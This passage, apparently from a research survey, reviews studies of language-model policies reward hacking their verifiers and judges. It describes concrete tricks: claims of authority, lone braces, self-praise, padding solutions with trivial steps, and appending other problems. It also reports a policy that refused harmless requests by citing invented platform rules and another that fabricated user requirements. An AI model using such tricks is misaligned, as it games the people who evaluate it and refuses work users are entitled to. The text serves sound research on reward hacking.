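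A policy this small almost never writes such answers unprompted. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers were of any of the 14 kinds. So the team fine-tuned the policy on its own correct solutions, with some replaced by worthless answers. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these rates between runs, so a string that a verifier often accepts was common in some runs and rare in others.

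Policies exploited the verifier in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the kind of answer with the highest exposure spread first. The kind with the highest false-positive rate spread first in 6 of these runs, and the kind that the policy produced most often at the start did so in 2. In 5 runs, the first kind to spread was neither of these.

In a later run, the team used only two kinds of worthless answer. One was a claim of authority that the answer is correct. The policy wrote it 2.13% of the time, and the verifier accepted it on 61% of problems. The other was a claim that a proof exists, with no proof. The policy wrote this one only 0.59% of the time, but the verifier accepted it on 90% of problems. With 256 answers per step, the exposures were

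claim of authority: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3

claim of a proof: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4

A static test would rank the claim of a proof as the worse flaw, but the policy exploited the claim of authority. The main runs had also given the team a formula for the step t at which a policy starts to exploit a flaw with exposure x:

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03·ln x

Doubling the exposure roughly halves the number of steps before exploitation takes off, as would happen if it took off after a fixed number of rewarded answers. For an exposure of 3.3, the formula predicts that exploitation will take off at step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. It took off at step 60.

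Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. Lyu and colleagues ran four tests in which the answer with the higher exposure had the lower false-positive rate. The policy exploited that answer first in all four, but in three it had switched to the other answer by step 300. A flaw with a high false-positive rate can therefore still matter in a long run, even if its exposure is lower. When the team repeated two runs with the winning answer blocked, the policy exploited a different answer only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

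The results also explain why a more accurate verifier can be worse to train against. R1-Distill-Verifier, which collapsed in the training runs by Huang and colleagues, judged the policy's ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the model it came from. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate verifier in all three runs, but the less accurate verifier in only one. The more accurate verifier accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, versus 13% for the other. Ordinary answers almost never look like a lone brace, so accuracy on them hardly reflects this flaw.

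Every exploit occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, no trick spread. GRPO's scaling of rewards explains much of the difference. If a verifier accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

At the start of training, the vulnerable verifiers accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which makes each accepted answer worth about 1.9. They accepted about 65% of answers to easy problems, which makes each accepted answer worth 0.7. For training to make a trick more common, verifiers also have to accept it more often than the average answer. A trick accepted 61% of the time is far above average on the hard problems but slightly below average on the easy ones, where training would make it rarer.

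These experiments cover one small policy, and the team planted the tricks. In the three runs without planted answers, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of output format. No policy exploited xVerify, which outputs only a verdict, but xVerify accepts worthless answers so rarely that the exposure formula would predict the same result for a judge of any format.

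### Biases that a policy finds late or can't easily use

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the bias in the reward instead of in the policy. A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer. In their set-up, one judge marks each answer against a rubric, and a second judge looks for one irrelevant feature:

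reward = rubric score + 0.5·b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output structure. The team recorded the rubric score separately, so they could see when the reward began to diverge from it.

Qwen3-4B was trained on two sets of tasks. The odds ratio in the table compares how common a feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

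| Feature | Instruction following: odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Health questions: odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings | – | never | 1.02 | 68 |
| Output structure | 0.86 | 301 | – | never |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each set of tasks, the policy found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. Training on the rubric score probably made such features more common before the bonus had much effect.

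The policy exploited the output structure more slowly than any other feature it found. In the other five runs with hacking, the feature became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps of when the hacking began. The output structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. When the team directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the structure in 66% of attempts and the other features in 95% to 100%. Apparently, a policy can't exploit a bias much if it struggles to write what the judge rewards.

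Formatting biases may still be harmful. The structure in this experiment was unusually strict, but almost any language model can produce bullet points and bold text, which sway many real judges.

The bonus for self-praise did the most damage. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. On Arena-Hard, which a language model judges, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, slightly above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may give higher scores for some of the features that the biased reward encouraged.

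### Training against judges with and without reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of judges that reason and judges that answer directly. They took a strong reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold" judge, whose marks stand in for true quality. It marked answers from 0 to 9, and the team used about 164,000 of these marks to train smaller Qwen3 judges. The direct judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the mark alone. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its marks. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

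1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

where s is the gold mark and ŝ is the judge's own. A judge that is wrong by three marks still gets 0.89. This second stage helped mainly by teaching the judges to finish their replies in the right format.

The team then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps, using the judge's expected score as the reward. Throughout training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

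Policies learned to exploit every direct judge. Most eventually earned the top mark of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their marks from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold marks peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell with the 14-billion-parameter judge. A penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't prevent the fall at any of the four strengths tested.

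Policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also earned nearly the top mark from their own judge, but their marks from the gold judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The table compares each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a static test, where 100 is perfect agreement, with what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' marks from the gold judge |
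|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, direct, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with full |
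| 8B, short reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Fell more severely than with medium |

The static test was almost no use for predicting the results of training. The direct 14B judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the reasoning 4B judge did, and the direct judge with rubrics had the highest agreement. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than one point but led to opposite results in training.

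Reasoning judges that were not trained on the gold judge's reasoning failed much as the direct judges did. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, still got worse, though less so than with a direct judge of the same size. Qwen3-4B with reasoning but no fine-tuning produced only small gains. The full 8B judge wrote 982 tokens of reasoning on average, and shorter reasoning made it a worse judge to train against.

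### What the successful policy had learned to write

The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to refuse harmless requests by citing a platform rule, which it made up to fit each request. It also added text that made the answer appear to have ended, followed by an assessment that praised the refusal. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of the policy's answers and found that it used this strategy consistently.

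The gold judge accepted these refusals even though it had been prompted to give very low marks to answers designed to win a high score. The team changed the prompt several times to target this pattern, without success. In one printed example, the gold judge treats the invented rule as real and concludes that refusing was correct. The judge wrote out a sensible argument from a false premise in its input, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it was swayed by false majorities.

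The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the Arena-Hard judge, which played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 writes its own answer and an explanation, then compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The table gives win rates after Arena-Hard's style correction.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, 8B pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
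| Llama policy, 4B pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

Both policies started as Llama-3.1-8B, which is far weaker than the other models in the table. The pairwise policy earned reward for answers that beat the others in their group. It learned to add requirements that the user had never stated and its own answer met, which made the other answer seem to fall short. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real requirements. Without the style correction, this policy won 99.2% of comparisons on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, more than any other model listed. A direct pairwise judge failed in training, as the direct pointwise judges had.

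Liu and colleagues suggest that the base models explain why the other two policies they trained did worse on Arena-Hard. This would fit the idea that a policy can exploit only what it sometimes produces.

The direct judges rewarded answers that the gold judge scored low, while at least one reasoning judge rewarded answers that the gold judge wrongly scored high. A trick that works on both the judge used in training and the gold judge looks like success, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning judges are harder to exploit.

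Copying the gold judge's reasoning may have helped the tricks work on the gold judge too. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b will probably make some of the same mistakes, so a policy that learns to fool the copy also learns to fool the original. This would explain why the reasoning judges that never saw the gold judge's reasoning produced no such "success". Liu and colleagues interpret the same result more favourably, as a sign that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is essential. The gold judge's marks can't help decide between these explanations, but ratings from human readers throughout training could.

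### The opposite result with a gold judge that doesn't reason

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a similar experiment on creative writing with a gold judge that outputs only a verdict. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, was trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it was right on 79% of new pairs. The team then used the judge's verdicts to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some to answer directly and others to reason first.

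The policies were trained with online direct preference optimisation. At each step, the policy writes two stories for the same prompt, the judge picks one, and training makes stories like the chosen one more likely. The reward is a choice between two stories rather than a score.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did on a static test, but the gold judge gave a higher peak rating to the policy trained on the direct judge in seven of eight matched settings. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. After their peak, ratings fell by an average of 60 points with direct judges and 130 with reasoning judges.

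A judge could become a worse source of reward as it became more accurate. The team saved one reasoning judge at several stages of its training. The version from step 250 agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time and the version from step 300 agreed 82.3% of the time, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

In both studies, the better policies generally came from judges with the same output format as the gold judge. That format was reasoning in Liu and colleagues' experiment and direct answers in Raychev and colleagues', though the latter had some exceptions to the pattern. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that their direct judges may have shared preferences with the gold judge that have little to do with good writing.

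A different model, Qwen3-235B, compared stories from two of the settings and preferred the policy trained on the direct judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. In one of these settings, 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line, so a high rating from the gold judge didn't mean the writing was varied.

Another possible explanation is how the judges learned to reason. Raychev and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges only for the final verdict. They chose this method after testing a 4B judge, which agreed with the gold judge 83.2% of the time when trained this way and 64.7% when trained to imitate Qwen3-32B's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues' judges that learned from verdicts alone also did badly in training. The two studies are consistent with the idea that reasoning helps only when a judge has learned from the gold judge's own reasoning. But the training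 algorithms and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't settle the question.

### Scalar heads in training

Neither experiment included a scalar-head judge. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared one with a written-verdict judge while training a companion chatbot to respond with empathy. Both judges learned from the same preference data. The scalar judge, WorldPM, has 72 billion parameters, and the larger of the two written-verdict judges has 32 billion.

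On a static test, the scalar judge was right 98.0% of the time and the larger written judge 93.3%. On answers from an unfamiliar model, the scalar judge's accuracy fell to 78.3% and the written judge's to 69.0%. The written judge got credit only if it was right in both answer orders, so the scalar judge's actual lead is smaller.

In training, the policy learned within a few steps to exploit the scalar judge by lengthening its answers to the maximum, whatever their quality. The preferred answers in the judge's training data tended to be longer, and the judge had learned to reward length itself. With the written judge, the reward rose steadily and the answers didn't become extremely long.

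The two judges differed in more than format. The written judge compared each answer with a good reference answer and gave a reward of 0 or 1. It was also used with another judge that rewarded human-sounding replies. When Zhang and colleagues gave the scalar judge a reference answer, hacking began after about 4,000 samples instead of 3,000. Restricting its rewards to 0 or 1 also delayed hacking. These changes explain part of the written judge's advantage, though the scalar judge still failed with them.

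The same project produced a written judge that a policy did exploit. The team trained two judges to tell human replies from machine-written ones. One saw only the reply, and the other also saw the conversation before it. The reply-only judge was right on 90.8% of ordinary examples and 90.6% of a harder set of replies that had fooled other language models. The judge that saw the conversation was right on 89.5% and only 31.3%. Training with the reply-only judge led to severe reward hacking, with replies that sounded natural but made little sense in context, although a developer would have chosen that judge on these figures. The team could use only the judge that saw the conversation. The harder set favoured the wrong judge, even though it was made of real exploits, because those exploits had worked on other judges.

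*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared a scalar head with a token-probability judge for training image generators. People checked how well the images matched their prompts. With 8-billion-parameter judges, replacing the scalar head with the probability of "yes" raised the score from 70.8 to 71.6 for one image generator and from 80.7 to 81.0 for another. Giving the judge a reference image for comparison helped more, raising the scores to 73.0 and 81.6.

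Training the judge on written explanations raised the second generator's score again, from 81.6 to 83.6. During policy training, the judge gives its "yes" or "no" before any explanation, so the explanation can't affect the reward. Learning to explain its verdicts can apparently help a judge even when it gives the verdict first.

Wu and colleagues also report that the token-probability judge resists reward hacking better, but their evidence is indirect. They measured how much the rewards varied during training and took a narrow spread as a sign that the policy had collapsed into producing similar images. But a policy that has finished learning could also have a narrow spread. Raw scores and probabilities are also on different scales, so their spreads are hard to compare.

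*SHE* (2025), a study of search results in online shops, found a similarly small difference in quality. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77.3 after training with a scalar judge and 77.7 after training with a generative judge. The study didn't measure reward hacking.

### When many small verdicts make up the reward

Some written judges check an answer step by step or criterion by criterion, and a formula combines the results into a reward. A policy can then exploit either the formula or the judge. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes both failures in training with a judge that checks each step of a maths solution. In one run, the policy learned to append another problem to its answer. The judge assessed that problem instead of the original and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

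In other runs, the policy exploited the way the reward counted correct steps. If three of a solution's four steps are correct, the share of correct steps is 0.75. Adding 16 trivial correct steps raises the share to 19 in 20, or 0.95, without fixing the mistake. This padding would raise the reward even if the judge assessed every step correctly. Under a different formula, the policy put its whole solution into a single step, so that one correct verdict earned the full reward.

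Rubrics can have a similar problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions and had a panel of three frontier models from different families check the results. With a weak judge, rewards rose a lot, but the panel didn't confirm the gains. The judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely touched on the right topic. Stronger judges made these errors much less often, though policies still exploited these judges to some extent.

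Better judging didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges with a rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without one preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the judges without a rubric, which are also language models, may share some errors with the judges they were checking. Still, if a rubric awards points for ten facts and deducts nothing for false statements, a policy can gain by writing everything that might earn a point, even when the judge applies the rubric perfectly.
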